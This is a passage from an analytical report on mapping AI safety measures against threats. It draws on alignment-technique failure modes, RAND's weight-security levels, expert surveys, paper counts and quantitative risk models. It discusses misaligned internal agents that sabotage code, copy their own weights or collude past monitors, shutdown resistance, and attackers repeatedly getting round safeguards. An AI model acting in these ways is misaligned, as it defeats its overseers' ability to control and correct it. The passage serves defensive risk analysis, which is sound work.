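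The discrepancy between the table and the text over iterated amplification affects the ranking. Dung and Mai name iterated amplification and Scientist AI as the techniques with the fewest failure modes. Iterated amplification has two in the table, the same number as representation engineering, but four in the text.

Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and expect future experiments to change it. It records two authors' reasoning rather than a poll of experts, and covers only a sample of techniques and failure modes. They deliberately left out monitoring, evaluations and governance, which they consider promising additional layers. A real developer may therefore still have some protection even where every technique in a column fails. For example, activity monitoring might catch a model that behaves well in training and badly in use, but the matrix has no row for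 monitoring.

### Recommendations and methods held in reserve

If alignment techniques share most of their failure modes, the risk of catastrophe is higher than one would expect from the number of techniques. Dung and Mai argue that developers should then proceed more cautiously, and that researchers should often favour a technique with unusual failure modes over one that fails less often but overlaps more with the rest. The argument is based on how much a technique adds to the others, and it makes sense as long as the unusual technique works reasonably well.

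Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects are better placed to develop Scientist AI and iterated amplification because they don't face the same competition as companies. Of the two, Scientist AI seems more practical to them, since it doesn't depend on people labelling or splitting up tasks and has no obvious limit on performance. The leading companies have the equipment to test whether debate can work within ordinary training and whether a small amount of it is enough to prevent early deception. Governments could make developers more willing to pay for safety and could influence how fast capabilities grow. Dung and Mai also want more research on how models generalise from alignment training, since six of the seven techniques fail there.

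Not all of these techniques fit together. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering combine easily with the standard training process. Debate and iterated amplification assume a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, whereas a standard model learns most of its abilities first. Scientist AI needs new designs and training methods. It could also serve as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent, but the agent might collude with it and would still have the weaknesses of its own training. Anyone combining two rows should check that developers can build the combination.

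Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve, such as POST agents, a proposed kind of AI agent designed not to resist being shut down. It isn't yet clear whether current training methods will produce systems that resist shutdown. If they do, developers would benefit from having an alternative ready. In a coverage matrix, a reserve method should count as no protection until somebody switches to it. Its value depends on noticing the problem early enough and being able to switch, which could be slow for something as basic as how a company trains its models.

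### A matrix of attackers and security levels

None of the seven failure modes in Dung and Mai's matrix involves an outsider, so the matrix does not cover the thief who copied the invented company's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, starts with the threat of theft instead.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and related fields. They listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to gain access to a model's weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to dishonest employees. They defined five classes of attacker by resources and skill, from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The experts rated how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and the researchers revised the scores after several rounds of feedback and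 workshops.

Each of the five security levels corresponds to one of the five classes of attacker. Level 3, for instance, should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. A measure against a route belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that route. If a route scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for the five classes, a measure against it becomes necessary at level 4. RAND adjusted the resulting lists in further consultations with experts.

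A developer can use this to find gaps by choosing the strongest attacker it needs to stop, listing every route that scores above 1 for that attacker, and looking for routes with no working measure. RAND identified eight routes that are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for one or both of the stronger ones. A company that has worried only about criminals may never have considered them.

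In Dung and Mai's matrix, any one technique that works is supposed to be enough. Most of RAND's measures can't replace each other, because they close different routes and a thief needs only one. Better protection against malware does not make up for poor physical security, and securing one copy of the weights well does not help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. A total or average score for the whole system could therefore hide an open route.

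RAND also requires redundancy at the higher levels, with two independent layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Each layer has to remain secure even if all the others have failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the test. This rules out layers that depend on each other, but it doesn't show whether the same unusual attack would get through several of them.

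### How much weight the security scores can bear

Each of RAND's scores is a rough judgement of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND calls it a "center of mass" of opinion because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the routes.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and weaker attackers, but much less about physical access, suppliers, human spies and the strongest states. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts also agreed more about which measures belong at a level than about which ones contribute most to security. RAND's framework is therefore more useful for finding missing measures than for deciding which existing ones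 a company could drop.

The safety tax matters here as well. At levels 4 and 5, the most controversial measures were those that would greatly reduce productivity, and RAND considered level 5 impossible in 2024. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the concrete measures. The developer recommends level 2 for models that could help with certain weapons, and judges that the harm to innovation from higher levels probably outweighs the benefit. It recommends level 4 for models that can automate a certain amount of AI research, but insists that the whole field must adopt that level. A coverage matrix should not credit the company with level 4 based on this recommendation, because the protection may depend on whether its competitors adopt it too. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes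 a national effort to reach the top level. Like Dung and Mai's suggestion of public money for Scientist AI, this would shift responsibility for a costly measure away from competing companies.

### Updates since 2024

The scores in RAND's 2024 report describe what was feasible that year, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. The only revision RAND lists, from June 2024, was minor. Nevo, the report's lead author, expects AI itself to make attackers with few resources more dangerous. If a route's score for criminals rises from 1 to 2, the measures against it move from level 4 down to level 3. A company that met level 3 under the old scores could then have a gap even though its security hadn't changed.

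RAND has since extended the framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 attack vectors and defines five new security levels, which supplement the levels for weights. A company could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

Know-how is harder to protect because it exists in documents, messages and people's heads as well as in code. An employee can give away an important method in a short conversation, and even the strongest security around the weights would not prevent it. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put most emphasis on limiting how many people know a complete method. A coverage matrix therefore needs separate columns for the theft of know-how and the theft of weights.

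In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a detailed standard for RAND's top level, level 5. The draft is for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and secure hardware.

Thiergart and colleagues also name a threat that was not among RAND's classes of attacker: an AI model that sabotages research or tries to copy its own weights outside the company. They treat it as a distinct kind of insider, but their draft contains no measures specific to it because they reason that defences against hostile states largely cover it already. This is plausible for theft, since a physical limit on how much data can leave the building works no matter who sends it. It is less convincing for sabotage,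 because an agent that already has permission to change the company's code doesn't need to break in.

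## Surveys, inventories and counts of research papers

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques, and RAND's experts scored ways of stealing a model. Matrices like these can reveal gaps only among the rows and columns their makers chose. To look for gaps across the whole field, researchers have polled experts on a wide range of measures, listed what companies and governments propose, and counted research papers. These methods cost much less than experiments, but they measure expert opinion, proposals and research effort, all of which can be plentiful even where protection is weak.

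### Asking experts which measures work

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts, out of 303 invited, on 27 safety measures drawn from a literature review. The respondents knew about AI safety or one of four areas of risk: critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They judged whether each measure would effectively reduce the risk and whether it was technically feasible. They also chose the ten measures they would most want to see combined.

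The three measures with the most support were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, audits by outsiders before a model's release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of respondents considered each of them effective in all four risk areas, and more than 40% put each in their preferred combination. Support varied by risk area, from 70% to 91% for incident reporting and from 70% to 86% for risk assessments. Whistleblower protection had lower but steadier support, between 66% and 75%. At most 76 people answered, so each respondent accounts for at least 1.3 percentage points and small differences between measures mean little.

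All three favourites would get the entry "informs a decision" in the invented company's coverage matrix. Respondents could pick ten measures, so they weren't recommending these three alone, but a developer that adopted only these three would have no cell marked "prevents". Audits and risk assessments also overlap because both rely partly on tests, so evaluation awareness could undermine both.

The ratings describe measures at their best, because Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well. An audit by a firm that the developer chose, with only a few days of access to the model, might deserve a much lower score. Even a well-informed rating of a good audit is a prediction, and nobody in the survey could check it against a count of harms that audits had prevented. Respondents also asked for specific threat scenarios.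 Without them, two experts who agree that a measure reduces CBRN risk may have different chains of events in mind.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later and larger survey, also does not rate how well measures work. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how the others answered. Its 272 experts rated how severe various risks are, who is vulnerable and who is responsible. The study proposes a separate Delphi exercise to rate measures. An analyst can therefore use the current survey's results to help choose the columns of a matrix, but not to fill the cells.

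The study suggests one reason a cell might stay empty. Its experts disagreed about responsibility, for example whether companies that supply computing infrastructure should be held responsible for harms from interacting AI agents. The study treats this as largely a disagreement about values, which more data will not settle. If each company thinks the measure is someone else's job, a gap can persist even though everyone knows about it.

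### Inventories of proposed measures

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, went through 13 documents from 2023 to 2025 that propose ways to reduce AI risks. The collection includes American government guidance, a draft of the European Union's code of practice, a Californian bill and the survey by Uuk and colleagues. The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or the University of Queensland, extracted 831 measures and sorted all but 16 into four categories:

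| Category | Entries | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security measures | 101 | Model safety engineering (38) |

Testing and auditing has more entries than all the technical and security measures combined. Of the 23 subcategories, staged deployment and protection against conflicts of interest have the fewest entries, with eight each, followed by model alignment with nine, whistleblower protection with ten and environmental impact with 11.

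These numbers partly reflect how finely each document divides its subject. Two government documents, one American and one British, supply 373 of the 831 entries, or 45%. A practice that a writer breaks into 20 steps can count as 20 entries, while whistleblower protection may count as one. Whistleblower protection has ten entries in total, but this is poor evidence that experts have a low opinion of it, since at least two-thirds of Uuk and colleagues' respondents considered it effective in every area.

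*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a draft released by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in July 2025, highlights how rarely the documents mention model alignment, despite its importance for catastrophic risks. Yet companies publish a great deal of alignment research. The most likely explanation is that most of the documents are guidance for organisations on managing AI, and their writers left the training of models to specialists. Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a measure is mentioned doesn't show how important or widely adopted it is, and that further work should find out which measures are neglected and which are only seldom mentioned.

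The team had hoped to use language models to extract much of the list, but the models of the time missed some measures, merged others and occasionally invented measures that appeared in no document. So the researchers checked everything by hand.

For a coverage analysis, the main weakness is that not all the documents link their measures to risks. Seven of the 13 do so explicitly, two do so by implication, and four don't. Even an explicit link can be vague. One document assigns an "AI alignment validation system" to the risk of an AI pursuing its own goals, but this pairing doesn't show which step of which scenario the system would interrupt, or how.

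MIT's researchers have since started to build the link. In April 2026 they released a web tool, described in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026), that shows risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now calls it a prototype that also connects measures and expert assessments, and tells users to distinguish measures from evidence that they work. Users can find candidate measures for a particular risk more quickly, but still have to establish whether any would stop a given scenario.

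### Inventories that start from a threat

An inventory is easier to use if it starts from a particular kind of harm. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers only CBRN threats and cyberattacks by non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. It groups current practice into five kinds of safeguard on three levels. For each kind, it discusses how developers apply it, the evidence, its limits and what research should come next.

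Two of the five, filtering the training data and further training after that, change the model itself. Two more, monitoring and access control, act during use; access control limits who can use which abilities. The fifth, evaluation before deployment, belongs to a separate level of governance because it informs decisions, as it does in the invented company's matrix.

The evidence on filtering shows why failure modes should be recorded for each practice. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* summarises experiments in which O'Brien and his colleagues filtered biological material out of training data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The models improved but stayed well below models that had learned from unfiltered data. Filtering did not help when the user supplied the harmful information along with the request. Training a model to break off harmful lines of output did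 help there, so the two defences complement each other. But none of the defences held up when an attacker combined further training with supplied information. A matrix with one column for each kind of attack would have shown both as covered and missed the combination.

A key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a rough measure of how strong safeguards are in general. Attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads had become less successful, but sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 7%. A safeguard that looks strong in a single-attempt test could therefore be weak against an attacker who keeps trying.

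GovAI's five practices do not include security for the model's weights. Applied to the invented company, the review would help most with the novice's column and much less with the thief's. Of the five safeguards, filtering is the main one that might still work after the weights are stolen. The review would do little about the internal agent, which falls outside its focus on terrorists and criminals. That scope is reasonable, but a developer that used the five practices as its complete list of safeguards would have those gaps.

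The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, has made a similar inventory for biological misuse. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) states that companies' frameworks list general safeguards without specifying which ones suit biological risks, and that measures in wider society have to complement technical ones.

### What developers' safety frameworks leave out

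A developer's safety framework, its policy for managing severe risks, ought to be the best place to find both the threats and the safeguards for a coverage matrix. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, rated the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn mostly from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best passage on each criterion from the 12 would score 54%.

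Of the twelve companies, only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways from a hazard to a harm. Meta scored 41% for risk modelling and xAI 31%, while the other ten scored between 4% and 29%. Meta's framework describes, for example, an AI that carries out a complete attack on a well-protected corporate network, and names the ability a model would need to do it. xAI breaks the development of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. No company published probabilities or severity scores for its scenarios.

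Without such a pathway, outsiders cannot check whether the safeguards cover the risk. Suppose a framework lists "biological weapons" as a risk and "output filters" as a safeguard. A reader can't tell whether the filter acts on the step where a novice most needs help, or whether the company has considered someone who already has the model weights. If the company sets out five steps, the reader can see which measure applies to each step and in which setting. There may be no measure for a step that takes place in a laboratory, but the reader can at least see that gap.

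The companies that described threats best, Meta and xAI, scored just 20% and 5% on treating risks, which covers safeguards, security and monitoring. Amazon had the most detailed account of its security, at 74%, but scored only 11% for identifying risks, so a reader of its framework would learn little about which scenarios the security measures are for.

The ratings also point to three industry-wide gaps. Nearly every company scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk it doesn't already know about, so columns for new threats will tend to appear late. The median score was 6% for processes meant to show that a misaligned model will not cause harm, so the internal agent's column has little in it on paper as well. No company scored above 10% on setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as the highest share of attacks that may succeed. Without targets for individual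 safeguards, outsiders cannot estimate how often a stack of them would fail.

These scores measure documents. A company may do less than it promises or more than it writes down (some of which appears in developers' risk reports), though a pathway that exists only inside the company doesn't help anyone who wants to check coverage from outside. SaferAI's researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good, and they acknowledge that SaferAI helped to write the framework of one company, the Emirati firm G42. They also scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Scores also depend on which evidence is used. Meta comes out a point ahead of Google DeepMind here, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

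### Counting papers

Research papers show where people are working on measures that may not be ready for use. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper into the category that fitted best. One of their aims was to help other funders avoid duplicating the companies' work and support different approaches.

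| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: better ways to train models on people's judgements | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability: explaining a model's inner workings | 19 |
| Robustness: better behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking: finding and inhibiting attempts to gain power | 3 |
| Honest AI: making models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
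| Safety by design: building systems that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms: creating small examples of misbehaviour to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems that interact | 0 |
| Control: limiting the harm a misaligned AI can do | 0 |

The top category shows how a field can produce many papers and still leave a gap. It includes five of the seven techniques in Dung and Mai's matrix, all but representation engineering and Scientist AI. All five fail under dangerous generalisation, so another 31 papers of the same kind might not help against it unless they change how the techniques work. Scientist AI, the only one of the seven that does not fail in that case, would probably belong under safety by design, which had two papers.

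Commercial motives help explain the imbalance. Delaney and colleagues considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback research helps with reputation and usefulness because it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful. The researchers expected little growth in companies' incentives to work on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and concluded that progress in these areas might be slow without governments, philanthropists or academics. Their analysis of incentives also allows for research that companies don't publish, which a count of papers misses.

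A low count can have causes other than neglect. Companies may withhold work that would help attackers or competitors, and they have good reason to say little about some defences. Outside researchers may be doing the work, as they were on control and multi-agent safety in 2024. Some measures also need money and staff more than papers, since a company can improve its locks or release a model in stages without discovering anything new. A count can also miss relevant papers, as the first version of Delaney and colleagues' count did because of an error in their code, which they later corrected.

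Such counts can go out of date quickly. As of mid-2024, the count included no papers on control from the three companies, though Delaney and colleagues did not list control among the areas likely to stay neglected. Two years later, it has a chapter in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of research priorities that experts agreed on at a meeting in May. A funder still relying on the 2024 count would be trying to fill a gap that others had already noticed.

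A larger and newer count, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), sorts papers by research community instead of by measure. It searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 relevant papers among about 102,000. It classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics (which covers present harms such as bias) and 609 as mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. The count can't show whether anyone is working on a particular measure, such as activity monitoring, but it suggests that duplication could be hard to see. Ethics researchers who study "transparency" and safety researchers who study "interpretability" are both trying to explain opaque models, but they seldom write papers together.

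The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* falls between a count and a matrix. It lists research agendas, with entries that name some of the people involved and give a "theory of change", or how the work is supposed to reduce harm. Its entry on classifiers, monitors and other safeguards around a running model names 15 researchers, describes a plan to build many hardened layers on top of an unsafe model, and marks the agenda as aimed at the average case. That label is a useful warning for a coverage matrix, because an adaptive adversary looks for the worst case. A paper count would have shown only the amount of activity in this area.

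Multi-agent safety looks like a stronger candidate for a gap, because two very different counts show little coverage of it. Delaney and colleagues' collection has no papers on it, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* places it among the risks covered by the fewest laws and policies. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes the collection of more than 1,000 governance documents that the map draws on. The evidence is still indirect. DeepMind had published papers on interacting agents in general, and a companion to the Singapore Consensus now includes multi-agent stability among its ten principles for managing agents.

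To confirm the gap, an analyst would have to write out a scenario and check the measures against it. At the invented company, one agent might write flawed code while a second agent, assigned to review it, approves it. If the activity monitor examines each agent's record separately, both records could look normal, and the cell marked "detects" would be wrong for this scenario.

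## Scenario models with probabilities, and choosing measures under a budget

A developer can use surveys and paper counts to find a neglected measure, but not to estimate how much harm it would prevent or judge whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. An output classifier and a better lock act on different scenarios, so comparing them requires a common unit. Risk analysts often use expected loss, which is the average yearly harm from a scenario, in money, lives or some other unit.

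### From a scenario to a number

The expected loss from a type of attack is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm of a success. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, worked this out for ransomware groups of about ten people that break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, then steal and encrypt their data. With little or no help from AI, they estimated:

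- attackers: 10 groups
- attempts: 200 a year for each group
- chance of success: 6.4%
- harm: about $0.8 million per successful attack, mostly the cost of recovery

That makes 2,000 attempts and 128 successful attacks a year, for a loss of about $102 million.

Each factor is itself calculated from smaller ones. The 6.4%, for example, is the product of the success probabilities of nine steps, including getting into the network (60%), running malicious software there (50%) and spreading to other machines (65%). Attackers have at least a 50% chance of succeeding at each step, but about 94% of attempts fail at one of them.

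The figure of ten groups is less certain. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminals or gangs that rent ransomware from a supplier, and assumed that 200 of them were groups of the right size. They kept the 40% they thought attacked companies of this size, then the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, then the 29% of those that get in through a software flaw. Their range is 1 to 40 groups, and changing only this number within that range would move the yearly loss from about $10 million to $410 million.

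Unlike the miss rates of two safeguards, the probabilities of the steps can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent. Each is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, so the product is exact. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes this point about a similar chain that leads to a biological attack. It also warns that a single chain understates the danger when attackers can choose between routes, such as different ways to acquire materials. If two independent routes each offer a 50% chance of success and the attacker can try both, the total chance is 75%. A safeguard that cuts one route's chance to 10% lowers the total only to 55%.

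### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree starts with an event and branches forward according to whether each safeguard works or fails. In one scenario, the invented company's internal agent tries to plant a flaw in the company's code. The monitor raises an alarm in 80% of cases, and somebody acts on the alarm in time in 70% of those, so the company stops 56% of attempts. The other 44% succeed, and in more than half of these the monitor raised an alarm but nobody acted on it in time.

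A fault tree starts with the harm and works back to its causes through "and" and "or" gates. For example, the flaw reaches customers if the agent plants it and either the monitor misses it or nobody acts in time. Analysts then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm. These sets help expose false redundancy. For the three monitors that read the same activity log, one cut set includes the failure of all three, but a smaller one replaces those three failures with a single failure of the log.

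*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes event trees and fault trees along with five other techniques. Analysts often combine the two, using an event tree to show the order of events and a fault tree to estimate the chance that each safeguard in the event tree fails.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events or quantities, each with a set of probabilities and arrows to those that depend on it. In the example, arrows would run from the state of the log to each of the three monitors. The network lets the analyst represent a shared cause in more detail than the beta factor allows, and revise the estimates after a test or an incident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) contrasts Bayesian networks with simpler models that often treat variables as independent, but notes that large networks are hard to compute and to fill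 with numbers. A yes-or-no event that depends on ten others can need 1,024 probabilities.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) includes defences as separate elements in such a network and estimates the chance that risk will cross a defined threshold. It recommends assessing realistically what each defence costs and how likely people are to apply it properly, since a defence may exist but not work.

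### The 2025 models of AI-enabled cybercrime

The ransomware estimate comes from one of nine models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025. They built the models to estimate how much the expected loss grows when attackers use AI. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state, and use RAND's five classes of attacker. Each model is a Bayesian network with the same four factors: attackers, attempts, chance of success and harm.

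Scores on two benchmarks link the scenario models to what AI can do. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. Murray and colleagues put the tasks in order of difficulty and tied each factor in a scenario to one of the benchmarks. They then asked experts to estimate each factor, assuming an AI that could solve a certain task and all the easier ones. An analyst can use these estimates to convert a new AI model's score into a new estimate of risk.

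Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, did this for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Each expert made 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks. A set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and made a second round of estimates.

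This took too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so Murray and colleagues instead used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts with five different professional backgrounds. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. To combine the estimates, they used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its range and calculates the resulting loss.

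For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the simulated experts' estimates gave these yearly losses:

| AI available to attackers | Most likely loss | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI of late 2025 | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |
| AI that can solve all the benchmark tasks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The first figure, $103 million, is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is higher, while the $102 million without AI comes from multiplying best guesses. Their similarity therefore doesn't mean that AI made no difference. AI has improved a great deal since late 2025, so the second row may be closer to the present.

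With the AI of late 2025, expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage by a leading state and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought this AI could hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from the method, because they often gave narrower ranges than in the estimates without AI. The narrower ranges removed some of the very high losses that pull up an average. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI reduces these risks.

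The simulated experts can be compared with human experts in only one scenario. There, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total loss, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. Nobody knows which group was right, but if the humans were, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

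Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Among the limits they list are these:

- Attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks, so data on success rates are poor.
- A step in the model either succeeds or fails, while a real attacker may partly succeed.
- Defenders do not respond to AI with better defences of their own.
- Entirely new kinds of attack are missing, and the nine scenarios do not add up to the world's total cyber risk.
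- Neither benchmark fits every factor. The chance that a victim pays depends on Cybench, although solving hacking puzzles says little about skill in negotiating a ransom.

### Where a safeguard enters the calculation

The nine models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's abilities, because they get around its safeguards or use a modified open model. The models therefore estimate the harm that safeguards need to prevent, not the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because determined attackers could get past them. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gains unrestricted access.

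That factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds. If a type of attack causes a loss of 100 units without AI and 250 with it, and safeguards deny the AI's help to 80% of attackers, the expected loss is 100 plus 20% of 150, or 130. Taking 20% of 250 would give 50, which wrongly assumes that the safeguards also prevent 80% of the harm attackers can cause without AI.

Other measures act on one of the four factors. In the ransomware example, halving the chance of success at any one step halves the loss, from $102 million to $51 million. The best step to target is therefore the one where halving that chance is cheapest, as long as the attackers have no way around it. A measure can also raise the attackers' costs, so that they make fewer attempts or give up. Good backups reduce the harm from a successful attack.

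An estimate of harm does not by itself show which measures to choose. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated the damage from programs that use AI to spread by themselves. Their median estimate of yearly damage was two to five times higher, reaching tens of billions of dollars, if that ability became widely available. They still disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most.

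### Turning test results into an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer uses refusal training, classifiers on requests and replies, identity checks and account bans. It also pays people who report ways around these safeguards, and fixes the weaknesses they find.

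To gather the evidence, specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represent the path to harm, and a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each tester gets the assistant to fulfil and how long it takes. Banning testers would interrupt the work, so the developer lets them continue and adds the time a real user would need to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

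The result is a cost in time, which the developer then converts into risk. Experts estimate how many novices try each year, how much damage a success would do, how long novices are willing to spend, and how their chance of success grows with the time they put in. The risk is

R = a·D·∫p(t)·f(t)dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to spend. The integral is simply the average chance of success across all these novices. The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and again with no assistant at all, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

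Safeguards change p(t) by making the same progress take longer. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant has a 10% chance of success after eight weeks, and getting the same requests past the safeguards adds six weeks. The novice now needs 14 weeks to reach 10%. If 40 in 100 novices would spend eight weeks but only ten would spend 14, the safeguards cut the number who reach a 10% chance by three-quarters, even though every novice could get past them with enough time.

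This approach is useful for a portfolio because the main test covers refusal training and the classifiers together. The result already reflects any overlap between them, so the developer doesn't have to assume that they fail independently. Repeating the test with one classifier switched off would estimate that classifier's marginal contribution.

Testing continues after release, since many more people can then look for weaknesses. In the example, the developer promises to correct the system within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a method that defeats all the safeguards. In the simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit because novices needed time to use the assistant's help. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, and the argument would fail for a harm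 that a user could cause in a few days.

The calculation also relies on assumptions that Clymer and colleagues admit are partly false, though they think developers can make them cautious enough. One is that attempts are independent of each other. Another, in the simulation, is that a newly published way around the safeguards doesn't change how many people try, although it could easily attract more. Similarly, Touzet and colleagues warn that phishing attackers learn from their first 100 failures, so the 101st attempt doesn't have the same odds as the earlier ones.

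Much of the evidence for the individual claims is expert judgement, and small doubts about each claim compound. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that high confidence in a safety case's main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim that supports it. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They still prefer it to having no model, but warn that very cautious inputs could cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

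### Choosing a portfolio

Once the developer has estimated each measure's cost and its effect on expected loss, it can compare whole sets of measures. *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems* (Mancuso, Compare and colleagues, 2017) develops a method for this and applies it to the airlock of a CANDU nuclear reactor. The method converts fault trees into Bayesian networks, then searches for the combinations of measures that leave the least risk at each level of cost. The basic rule is to reject a portfolio if another one costs no more and leaves less risk.

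The usual alternative is to rank the parts of a system by how much each contributes to the risk and deal with the worst first. Mancuso and colleagues found that their method left considerably less risk than ranking did for the same money. In workshop slides from the same year, Mancuso (2017) explains that ranking ignores budgets and how measures work together, and that each choice affects later ones, so the final set may not be the best. Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to accidents in which timing matters in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident scenarios*.

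An invented example shows how the method works. Scenario A, misuse of a public chatbot, carries an expected loss of 100 units a year. Scenario B, sabotage by an internal agent, carries 60. The developer can spend up to 6 units on four measures:

- a classifier (cost 2) cuts A to 30% of its original loss
- account checks (cost 1) cut A to 60%
- a monitor (cost 2) cuts B to 40%
- a sandbox (cost 2) cuts B to 30%

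All four would cost 7, so the developer has to leave out at least one. If the effects are independent, the classifier and the checks together cut A to 18 units (100 × 0.3 × 0.6), and the sandbox cuts B to 18, for a total of 36. Replacing the checks with the monitor leaves 30 units from A and 7.2 from B, for a total of 37.2.

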